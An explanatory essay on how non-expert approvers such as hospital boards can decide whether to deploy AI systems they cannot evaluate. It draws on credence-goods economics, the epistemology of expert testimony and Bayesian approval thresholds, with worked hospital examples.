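# How non-experts can decide whether to approve an AI system they cannot evaluate

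## What the approver has to decide without testing the system

When hospitals, government departments and companies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from outside suppliers, the person or body with the authority to allow the deployment often lacks the skill or access to test the system. That person or body is the approver. The supplier, or vendor, usually knows more about the system and gains from approval. Non-experts have long faced similar decisions about medicines, bridges and car repairs, and several fields have studied them. Philosophers ask when it is rational for people to believe an expert whose reasons they cannot follow. Economists study markets in which sellers know more than buyers, and medical researchers have worked out how to act on tests that are sometimes wrong.

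### Who approves, and what they can choose

In a hospital the approver is often a committee. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital whose medical directors decided together to put a language-model tool into live use, after consulting lawyers, security staff and clinicians. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* recommends a committee that also includes data scientists, ethicists and patients. Many hospitals would struggle to assemble one. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, most lack the infrastructure and trained staff to govern AI. Time is also short. Some clinicians in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of AI note-taking tools, said their hospitals decided before fully assessing the products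 on trial.

A public buyer, such as a ministry or a national health service, chooses on behalf of people who may have no other provider. In 2018 Britain's National Health Service deployed a chatbot to give health advice and direct patients to doctors. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot misread what patients wrote, missed symptoms and sent people to emergency services unnecessarily.

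Company directors are even further from the product. They typically see a paper from management, which may summarise the vendor's material. The law in some places allows for this. Delaware's corporation statute, which governs many large American companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and carefully selected outside experts.

All of these approvers have the same five choices. They can approve the system, refuse it, wait for more evidence, or pass the decision to someone better placed to make it. They can also approve it in part, for example in one department or only with a clinician checking the results. Every choice has a drawback. Refusal keeps the existing arrangement, including whatever mistakes overworked staff already make. Waiting does the same for a time, and is worthwhile only if the new evidence could change the decision. An approver who passes the decision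 on must still choose whom to trust.

Partial approval can be reasonable where full approval is not, although it may deliver much less than the buyer hoped. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested whether AI tools could pick out the messages that described a medical hazard among 2,000 texts from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. For use without a physician, the researchers required a tool to flag at least 80% of the hazardous messages and leave at least 80% of the harmless ones unflagged. No tool or combination of tools met both requirements. Two arrangements met a looser target, under which clinicians reviewed every flagged message, but one flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages and the other 878, so clinicians would still have had to read most of them.

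### Why the quality of an AI system is hard to see

Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A shopper can judge clothes by inspecting them before paying, and a wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but cannot tell whether a cheaper repair would have worked or whether the garage did the work it billed for (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

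Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, count software among the prime examples of credence goods and note that economists use the term in two senses. In the first, buyers do not know what they need but can observe how well the purchase serves them. In the second, buyers know what they want, such as organic food, but cannot observe whether they received it.

An AI system that sorts patient messages raises both difficulties. A hospital may not know whether it needs an elaborate system or a simple list of alarm words. Even after a year of use, it may not know how many urgent messages the system marked as routine, because some of those patients recovered and others sought help elsewhere. Finding out takes a lot of work. Basu and colleagues, for example, had three physicians read each message without seeing the AI's answers, and a senior physician settle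 the remaining disagreements.

Competition between sellers does not necessarily solve the problem. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled a competitive market of this kind and found no equilibrium without fraud. Even an honest AI vendor can mislead a buyer. Economic models of credence goods generally assume that the seller can work out what the buyer needs, but an AI vendor may not know how well its system will work in a particular hospital, since performance depends on the local setting.

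Research on predicting kidney injury shows how large that dependence can be. The usual score for such models is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* lists one model that scored 0.720 in its developers' own evaluation, 0.577 in one outside group of patients and 0.798 in another. Another model's score fell from 0.911 to between 0.760 and 0.865 across four outside sites. A buyer who saw only the developers' figure could not have known which result to expect. The hospital's own success would be an equally poor guide for the next buyer. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* warns that strong local results may reflect patterns peculiar to one site.

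Language varies between settings too. The Medicaid messages that Basu and colleagues studied had a lower reading level than a comparison set of scenarios written by physicians, and 59% of the messages contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the scenarios. A system that does well on scripted cases has therefore not been tested on the kind of messages it will have to sort. Borycki and colleagues say that one common procurement failure is that nobody establishes whether an algorithm is valid at the site buying it.

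The product can also change after the purchase. Many AI products run on a general-purpose model that another company maintains, and a new version of that model can change the product's behaviour without a new decision by the buyer. New versions also quickly make published tests out of date. In a study published in August 2026, Basu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ten weeks later, Cai, Bi and colleagues published results for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026). An approver who relies on a study like these needs to know which version the vendor's product uses and how long it will keep using that version.

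### Whether anyone should approve what they do not understand

One might object that nobody should approve a system they cannot understand, because they would have to rely on other people's word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Plato and Locke both thought testimony an inferior source of belief, because the hearer does not check the report and depends on someone else's reliability and sincerity. Directors on a hospital board who cannot follow the case for a system may not notice when the case is bad, and will find it hard to justify their decision to a patient whom the system has harmed.

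Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, describes "compliance without understanding", in which hospitals complete the required assessments and approvals although the people in charge do not know how to tell whether the system works. Her examples include a widely used sepsis alarm that performed poorly at its standard settings, and a care-management algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used cost to predict need. She offers the lack of understanding as a hypothesis and chose the cases to illustrate it. The cases do not show what kind of understanding was missing. A trial on local patients could have revealed the sepsis alarm's poor performance even if nobody on the board knew how the alarm worked.

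Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people can rationally believe a claim they have not investigated, and perhaps never could, if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has investigated it and has good reasons to believe it. He argued that this holds even if they would not understand those reasons on hearing them. A complex culture knows far more than any member can check, so if belief on authority were irrational, individuals would become less rational as their culture learned more, which is hard to accept. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it came about.

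Hardwig also concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient, for example, should not diagnose an illness after reading a little about it. By the same reasoning, a director who spends a weekend reading about language models may have good questions, but should let the experts judge the answers. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that even people who value their autonomy can justify believing on authority.

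Hardwig's concessions matter to an approver nearly as much as his main argument. A layperson can detect only the more obvious quacks. When experts disagree, the layperson has to suspend belief or settle the matter on grounds that are not rational. A layperson may also reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, as every vendor does. Finally, a chain of trust must end with somebody who holds the evidence. When a system is new to a hospital, perhaps nobody does. The board trusts a consultant who has read the vendor's results, but the vendor has tested the system only elsewhere. Even where the evidence exists, the board has to work out which experts deserve its trust, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman later proposed tests for this.

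The philosopher Alex John London answered the objection in 2019 with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Relying on explanations has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London argued that when causes are this poorly understood, careful testing of results deserves more weight than a plausible explanation, and that insisting on a less accurate system because people can interpret it puts patients at risk.

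Critics of opaque systems often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. London replied that the rating was accurate for the data, because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. It would be a mistake, though, to use the prediction to decide who needs intensive care. London therefore wanted hospitals to use each system only for the task on which researchers have validated it, to compare it with existing practice in trials, and to keep checking it after deployment.

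This argument covers well-tested systems, but approvers often face systems that nobody has tested well. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, only 5.5% of the records charted in detail reported validation at an outside site or at several centres. The comparison with drugs is also limited, because an AI system, unlike aspirin, can change after a hospital buys it. A board that cannot test a system may also be unable to judge someone else's test, in which case it must again rely on experts, as Hardwig described. Explanations may also have uses beyond establishing a system's accuracy. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions.

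### How evidence changes a probability

An approver who relies on other people's reports and tests needs a way to decide how much each should count. If experts endorse good systems more often than bad ones, an endorsement should raise the approver's confidence, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the increase. Hardwig maintained that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence of the expert's competence and not of the claim itself, but that distinction matters little to someone who has to act.

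The rule starts from a prior, which is the probability of a claim before one counts a given piece of evidence. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 0.75, for example, corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The rule then reads:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

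In the Medicaid example, physicians judged 165 messages hazardous and 1,835 harmless, so the odds that a message picked at random is hazardous are about 1 to 11. The best balanced combination of tools flagged 68.5% of the hazardous messages and 42.5% of the harmless ones. The ratio of these two rates, called the likelihood ratio, is about 1.6, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 7. Counting messages gives the same result. The tools flagged about 113 hazardous messages and 780 harmless ones, so 13% of flagged messages were hazardous, compared with 8% of all messages. The absence of a flag lowers the probability that a message is hazardous to about 5%.

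Both percentages matter, because a tool that flagged 95% of hazardous messages would be useless if it also flagged 95% of harmless ones. The same reasoning applies to evidence that a whole system is sound, meaning that it performs in the approver's setting as the vendor claims. A sound system will very probably look good in a sales demonstration, but so will most unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the demonstration should barely affect the board's confidence. In practice, it is hard to find out how often unsound systems come with the same evidence, because vendors have little reason to publish that figure.

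### The hospital case

In an invented example, a hospital board has to decide whether to approve an AI system that sorts incoming patient messages by urgency. No one on the board can test it. If the board approves the system and it is sound, the hospital gains $1 million over a year from saved staff time and quicker responses. If it is unsound, urgent messages go unread for too long, and the hospital loses $4 million through harm to patients and the cost of putting things right. If the board refuses the system, the hospital neither gains nor loses anything. Before considering any specific evidence, the board puts the probability that the system is sound at 0.60.

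These numbers are assumed, and they simplify a good deal. Using them means putting a price on harm to patients, which some board members might refuse to do. They also treat every system as either sound or unsound, but Basu and colleagues found arrangements that were adequate only when clinicians reviewed the flagged messages. "Sound" therefore has to mean sound for a particular use in a particular hospital. The board thinks the system is more likely to be sound than not, but that does not settle whether to approve it, because an unsound system would cost four times what a sound one would bring in. Whether 0.60 is enough depends on the approval threshold, the lowest probability of soundness at which approving has a better expected result than refusing.

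## How confident an approver needs to be

### The approval threshold

To derive the threshold, let *p* be the probability that the system is sound, *G* the gain from approving a sound system and *L* the loss from approving an unsound one, with both amounts measured against refusing. Approving is then worth, on average,

*p × G − (1 − p) × L*

and refusing is worth zero. Approving is better when *p × G* is larger than *(1 − p) × L*. Solving for *p* gives the point at which the two options are equally good:

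*approval threshold = L / (L + G)*

In the hospital case, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. The board's prior is only 0.60, which gives approval an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −$1.0 million, so the board should not yet approve. Its prior odds are 1.5 to 1 and the threshold is 4 to 1, so it would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. With the gain fixed at $1 million, it moves as follows:

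| Loss if the system is unsound | Approval threshold | Average value of approving at a probability of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 0.33 | +$0.4 million |
| $1 million | 0.50 | +$0.2 million |
| $1.5 million | 0.60 | 0 |
| $2 million | 0.67 | −$0.2 million |
| $4 million | 0.80 | −$1.0 million |
| $9 million | 0.90 | −$3.0 million |

A table like this shows how far an estimate could be wrong without changing the decision. At a probability of 0.60, the board should refuse unless the loss is below $1.5 million, which is less than half the board's estimate. Board members therefore don't need to settle yet whether the loss would be $3 million or $5 million.

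Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a threshold for this decision in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it. The benefit, B, is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease. The harm, H, is how much worse off it leaves a patient who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H), which equals H / (H + B). A sound AI system corresponds to a patient who has the disease, because approving it, like treating the patient, helps.

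Doctors' thresholds vary as widely as the table suggests. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain that a patient has lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. The formula works only if the probability and the outcomes are independent. A director who lowers the estimated probability that a system is sound because its failure would be terrible counts that failure twice, since the loss already includes it.

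### What it is worth to find out more

An approver can also ask for a test before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added this option to a doctor's choice between treating and withholding treatment, and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between, where the result can change the decision.

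The same reasoning limits what the hospital board should spend on finding out whether the system is sound. Suppose someone could tell the board for certain. There is a 60% chance that the system is sound, in which case the board would approve it and gain $1 million. Otherwise the board would refuse and lose nothing, so its average gain would be $0.6 million. Without the answer, the board's best choice is to refuse, which is worth zero. Perfect information is therefore worth $0.6 million to this board, and no real investigation can be worth more.

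Most assessments are worth far less. If an assessment passes 90% of sound systems and 30% of unsound ones, a pass would raise the board's probability that the system is sound from 0.60 to 0.82, just enough to approve. The board would approve a sound system in 54% of all cases and an unsound one in 12%, so the assessment is worth 0.54 × 1 − 0.12 × 4 = $0.06 million, or $60,000. If it passed 40% of unsound systems instead, a pass would raise the probability only to 0.77. The board would refuse whatever the result, and the assessment would be worth nothing unless the board could combine it with other evidence.

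If the better assessment costs $20,000, the two thresholds are about 0.58 and 0.96. Below 0.58 the board should refuse without commissioning it, and above 0.96 it should approve without it. The assessment is barely worth buying at 0.60. It is clearly worth buying at 0.90, even though the board would already be willing to approve, because a bad result could save it from a $4 million loss.

Investigations also take time. If the certain answer took three months to arrive and the board still counted only one year's results, a sound system would have nine months left to bring gains, and the answer would be worth at most $0.45 million. The same limit applies to the cost of a trial run, which is another way to buy information.

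### Where the starting probability comes from

The threshold is of little use without a reasonable prior to compare it with. A common starting point is a reference class, a group of similar past cases with known outcomes. The approver works out what share of them succeeded, then adjusts for how the present case differs. It is best to choose the class before hearing the vendor's presentation, since there are usually several options, which can give very different estimates.

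Some of the best-documented examples are medical reversals, in which research shows that an established practice is no better than an older or simpler one. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading journal published between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice, which failed in 146 articles (40.2%) and held up in 138 (38.0%). The rest were inconclusive. New practices did better. Of the 981 articles that tested one, 756 (77%) found it superior to standard care.

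*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 randomised trials, of which 1,644 concerned established practices. It found 396 reversals, in which a trial contradicted an established practice, after excluding 19 that systematic reviews disputed. One concerned a chest-compression machine for people in cardiac arrest, which American regulators had cleared for sale in 2002. In the trial, 3.1% of patients treated with the machine left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% of those who received manual compressions.

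The failure rate in this larger review depends on the denominator. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that 13% of all the randomised trials were reversals, but that total includes trials of new treatments, which by definition cannot be reversals. Among trials of established practices, the share is 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found a lower share in cancer journals, where 64 of 495 trials of established practices were reversals, or about one in eight.

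These figures don't measure the share of all medical practices that do not work. Researchers have more reason to test practices they already doubt, which would push the failure rate up. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked at only three journals, and they acknowledge that editors' decisions about what to publish may have affected the count. They also counted a practice as established even if its use was not widespread.

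For AI systems, the lowest failure rates come from counts of recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that 43, or 4.8%, were recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950, or 6.3%, were recalled. A board that treated every device without a recall as sound would start with a prior of about 0.95 that a device is sound, and would approve it at once.

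A device that has never been recalled may still be faulty, because a recall happens only after someone has noticed a fault. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools in use never undergo systematic re-evaluation. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only three of the 1,357 devices to studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Reporting channels are also new. Taylor (2026) reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, was still extending its error-reporting network to AI in August 2026. Newer devices have also had less time to fail. In the study by Ren and colleagues, half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation.

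The recall data are more useful for adjusting a prior than for setting one. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The gap narrowed when they adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. A missing study is a reason to lower the prior, but probably by less than the raw threefold difference suggests.

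Surveys of businesses seem to show far more failure. Sinch, which sells customer-messaging services, surveyed more than 2,500 senior decision-makers in 2026. TechRadar reported that 74% of organisations had rolled back or shut down at least one customer-facing AI agent. This is the share of organisations, not of agents. If every organisation ran ten agents, and each agent independently had a 13% chance of being shut down, about 75% of organisations would have shut down at least one. According to CX Dive, the rate was higher, at 81%, among organisations with mature governance. They may be better at noticing faults, or they may run more agents.

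Many projects end before anyone outside the company sees them. CIO Dive reported a 2025 survey by S&P in which the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept before they reached production. Such projects belong in the reference class for a company deciding whether to build a system, but not for a hospital buying a finished product, which has already got past that stage.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, show that when and why organisations abandon AI systems looks different in public reports than in a survey of practitioners. In a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, they found 91 cases of abandonment. The system was already in use in 85% of these cases, and ethical concerns played a part in 81 of them. The practitioners they surveyed described 12 abandoned systems. Many of these had never been deployed, and the usual causes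 were technical difficulties, shortages of money or skills, and company politics. The database relies on public reports, so it mostly contains failures that journalists or campaigners found worth reporting.

Some withdrawn systems were sound. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes health systems that dropped tools because patients ignored them or because the supplier of their electronic records had made the tools redundant. A tool that performs exactly as the vendor claimed may still not be worth keeping, in which case the error was in the estimated gain.

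Trials come closest to showing the hospital board whether a system helps. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* describes an earlier review of 39 randomised trials of AI-assisted tools, 76.9% of which favoured the tools. Most of the trials were small, and only 20.5% had a low risk of bias. Trials with disappointing results are also less likely to be published, and a tool that worked at the trial hospital may do worse elsewhere, as the kidney-injury models did.

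The board therefore has good reason to start below 0.77. Its figure of 0.60 is a judgement, and another board could defend 0.50 or 0.70. All three are below 0.80, so the decision for now would be the same.

### What refusal costs

Refusal is worth zero in the formula only because gain and loss are measured against the present arrangement. Suppose the board learns that the hospital's current way of sorting messages delays some urgent ones and causes $0.5 million of harm a year, which its estimates had ignored. A sound system would prevent that harm, so the gain rises to $1.5 million. An unsound system would replace the old harm with its own, so the additional loss falls to $3.5 million. The threshold is now 3.5 / 5 = 0.70. At 0.60 confidence the board should still refuse, but approval is worth −$0.5 million instead of −$1.0 million, and the board would need less evidence to change its mind.

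The board can investigate this without any skill in AI. It could ask clinicians to regrade a sample of last year's messages and compare their grades with how long each patient waited for a reply. A hospital where a nurse reads every message within an hour should demand more of a new system than a hospital where messages go unread for two days.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in drug regulation. Stricter standards keep out more useless drugs but also delay or reject more good ones. Drug trials are conventionally designed so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) looked for the limit that would minimize expected harm, using data on the burden of disease in the United States to weigh the two kinds of error. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which they treated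 as having no existing therapy, the best limit in their analysis was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5% was too lenient.

These percentages give the chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial. An approval threshold instead sets how likely a product must be to work, given all the evidence. But both depend on the stakes in the same way. Patients who will soon die without a new treatment have less to lose from a useless one, so it makes sense to accept weaker evidence.

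Fast approval can also do harm. Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite bevacizumab, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 under a programme that speeds up access to promising drugs. Later research showed that it did not help patients live longer, although it cost $88,000 per patient a year. The FDA withdrew the approval for that use in November 2011. Herrera-Perez and colleagues add that doctors are slow to give up an ineffective practice once it is established. If the same is true of hospital software, the loss from a bad approval could continue well beyond the single year the board has counted. A workable way to stop using the software would limit that loss, so the board could approve it with less confidence.

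The two kinds of harm are hard to compare by counting cases. Investigators can often identify the patients whom an approved product injured, but the patients whom a refused product would have helped usually don't know it, and nobody records them. An approver who compares only the documented cases will therefore tend to refuse too often.

### Losses to other people, rare disasters and blame

The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. In 2026 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65, was running a pilot in six states that used AI to reduce wasteful procedures. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes an 83-year-old man with a narrowed spinal canal. Medicare refused three times to pay for a steroid injection that was part of his planned treatment, so it saved money while he remained in pain. After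 the third refusal, he learned that AI had made the decision.

The refusal may not have been a medical mistake. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list steroid injections for this condition among their reversals. In a trial of 441 patients, adding a steroid to a local anaesthetic made no significant difference to pain or disability after six weeks. But the trial does not settle whether it is fair for the programme to keep the savings while patients are harmed by its errors.

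In the hospital case, much of the gain is staff time, which benefits the hospital, and much of the loss is harm to patients. Suppose only $1 million of the $4 million loss would fall on the hospital, as compensation and repairs. A board that counted only that $1 million as the loss would have a threshold of 0.50 and would approve the system if it were 0.60 confident in it, but would reject it at the same confidence if it counted the full $4 million.

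Djulbegovic and colleagues let the decision-maker give harms more weight than benefits. If the board counted every dollar of loss double, its threshold would rise to 8 / 9, or about 0.89. Choosing a weight makes the board's value judgement explicit, but does not show that it is right or that patients would agree with it. A board may also decide that no saving justifies certain harms. It could require, for example, that no group of patients wait longer for an urgent reply than they do now, and apply the threshold only to systems that meet this condition.

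Rare disasters make the threshold harder to set. Suppose that, on top of the $4 million, an unsound system has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, perhaps by hiding the same kind of urgent message for months in every clinic the hospital runs. This adds $5 million to the expected loss and raises the threshold to 9 / 10 = 0.90. If the chance is 0.1%, the threshold is only 0.82. No one on the board can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and recall data will not help much, because a few dozen recalls are too few to estimate the chance of such a rare event. The hospital might also not survive a loss that large, so it could not count on gains from later decisions to make up for it.

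Changing a proposal so that its worst outcome is smaller is usually more productive than refusing anything that might conceivably lead to disaster. The present arrangement might lead to disaster too, so a rule of refusal would forbid every option and give no guidance. The hospital could instead let the system move messages up the queue but never down, or have a nurse read every message by the end of the day whatever its grade. The board would then no longer need to know the exact probability of disaster. If no such limit is possible, the calculation is too fragile to justify approval on its own.

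The people who decide also have their own interests. A director may expect public blame if an approved system harms someone, but little credit if it works and no criticism for refusing a good one. If the blame matters 19 times as much to the director as the credit, the director's personal threshold is 19 / 20 = 0.95. The director would then reject a system with a 0.90 probability of being sound, even though approving it would bring the hospital 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = $0.5 million on average.

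Something similar may affect doctors. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the thresholds doctors use in practice have often looked very different from the model's, and that some later versions of the model include regret. A board could reasonably count regret as part of the loss, provided it also counts the regret it would feel on learning that a system it refused would have saved a patient.

A board can also face pressure to approve a system, for instance when a chief executive has already announced an AI strategy. In the survey by Chappidi and Singh, practitioners described five systems that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but that went ahead. A board can guard against both kinds of pressure by writing down its estimates of the gain, the loss and the prior before it meets the vendor. Later reviewers can then judge the decision by what the board knew at the time.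 The board should also review its refusals, for example by checking after a year how many urgent messages the old arrangement delayed.

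## Telling which experts to trust

Much of the evidence that could raise the hospital board's confidence from 0.60 to 0.80 will come from specialists, who may disagree. Suppose the board consults two specialists, and one says the message-sorting system is sound while the other expects it to miss urgent messages that patients write in slang. Both have impressive titles, and no director can follow the technical part of the dispute.

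In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice in this position can have good reasons to believe one expert over the other. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman replied that people who cannot follow the experts' reasons may still have evidence that one expert's are better than the other's. He discussed five sources of such evidence: the arguments each expert offers, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who certify experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

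### Arguments

Novices can check little of what experts say in a technical argument, but they can see how each expert handles the other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because people can be coached to give them.

In *Experts*, Grundmann doubts that debating performance deserves substantial weight. A quack may debate as well as a real expert, and a layperson who tries to count only the good objections would need expertise to recognise them. A specialist who works for the vendor has probably also rehearsed answers to common objections, while a critic may be seeing the product for the first time.

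The board can ask each specialist, "What result on our own messages would show that you are wrong?" The critic might concede if the system caught 90 out of 100 urgent messages written in slang. The hospital's clinicians can collect such messages and judge their urgency, so this part of the dispute no longer depends on who argues better. The board should be wary of a confident specialist who cannot name any such result.

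### When more experts mean more evidence

Suppose the specialist who favours the system finds a colleague who agrees. In Goldman's view, whether this should sway the board depends on how the colleague reached that opinion. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice has counted the guru's opinion, the followers' opinions add no further evidence, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

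This follows from Bayes' rule. When two experts endorse a system, the combined likelihood ratio is:

*likelihood ratio of the first endorsement × (chance that the second expert agrees with the first if the system is sound ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is unsound)*

An expert who blindly follows the first will agree whether or not the system is sound. The chance of agreement is 1 either way, so the second endorsement adds no evidence. The same is true of an expert who agrees with the first 80% of the time whether the system is sound or not. The second opinion counts only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

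In the hospital case, suppose a specialist endorses 80% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. One endorsement raises the board's probability from 0.60 to 0.75, which is not enough to approve. The effect of a second depends on what the second specialist did:

| What the second specialist did | Chance of agreeing if the system is sound | Chance of agreeing if it is unsound | Board's probability after both endorsements |
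|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the first | 100% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Looked for mistakes in the first specialist's work | 90% | 60% | 0.82 |
| Tested the system separately | 80% | 40% | 0.86 |

The second specialist therefore does not need to be fully independent. Someone who starts from a colleague's report but looks hard for mistakes in it can still take the board past 0.80.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle that an opinion adds nothing if it depends on someone else's, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. Alves and Posselt explain his argument in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with the example of people who follow a weather forecaster, who may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. Similarly, hospital managers who can't assess an AI system might still know which consultants have served them well.

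A second calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the board thinks its specialist is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. A competent specialist endorses 90% of sound systems and 30% of unsound ones, while an incompetent one endorses 60% of both. An endorsement then raises the board's probability that the system is sound from 0.60 to 0.71. The board then learns that another hospital, which knows the specialist's earlier work, has followed the same recommendation without examining the system. If hospitals follow such recommendations from 90% of competent specialists and 30% of incompetent ones, the board's probability rises to 0.77, because the other hospital's decision is evidence that the specialist is competent. Goldman's formula still holds, because the hospital is more likely to follow a specialist who is right. Its decision would add no evidence if it were just as likely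 to follow an incompetent specialist.

The opinions of experts who have never met can also duplicate one another. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines one person who tells the sex of chickens from their head movements and millions who tell it from their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the methods disagree about a chicken, the millions count for no more than the one person, because anyone who knows what one of the millions thinks can predict what the rest think. Likewise, the opinions of ten specialists who have all read the vendor's only validation study count for little more than one specialist's.

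A vendor can easily collect many endorsements by sending the same summary to many people, so it helps to ask each supporter whether they examined the system themselves and on what data. A small group whose members examined the system independently may deserve more weight than a larger group whose members did not.

### Credentials and signs of dishonesty

Degrees, professional accreditation and senior posts show that other experts have judged someone competent. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that citizens can use such signs to decide which scientists to believe, often after a simple web search. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) reports that she ranks a doctorate above a master's degree, active research above a doctorate, and major grants and awards above active research. She also gives weight to expert consensus and to whether people respond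 responsibly to criticism.

A ranking like this can rule out obvious amateurs, but both of the board's specialists would probably pass. Levy points out that in long-running disputes, both sides tend to have experts with excellent credentials. The campaigners who cast doubt on climate science recruited a former president of the American National Academy of Sciences and set up their own institutions and prizes. A genuine credential can also be in the wrong subject. A professor of machine learning may never have watched a nurse sort patient messages, so the board should ask, "Which systems that do this job in a hospital have you evaluated?"

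Anderson also listed warning signs of dishonesty. In Grundmann's summary, they include past fraud, misrepresenting other people's arguments, picking only favourable evidence and avoiding peer review. The board can easily check for some of these. If one specialist summarises a second specialist's position, the board can ask the second whether the summary is fair. It can also count how many of the published studies each specialist mentioned. Passing these checks does not show competence, though, since many honest and impartial people are not experts.

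### Interests, and what happens when advisers disclose them

Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a novice to find out. His main evidence is a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This does not prove bias, since the companies may have paid for analyses mainly where they expected good results. But a favourable report is weak evidence if its sponsor would rarely have released an unfavourable one. An unfavourable report from the same sponsor would be much stronger evidence.

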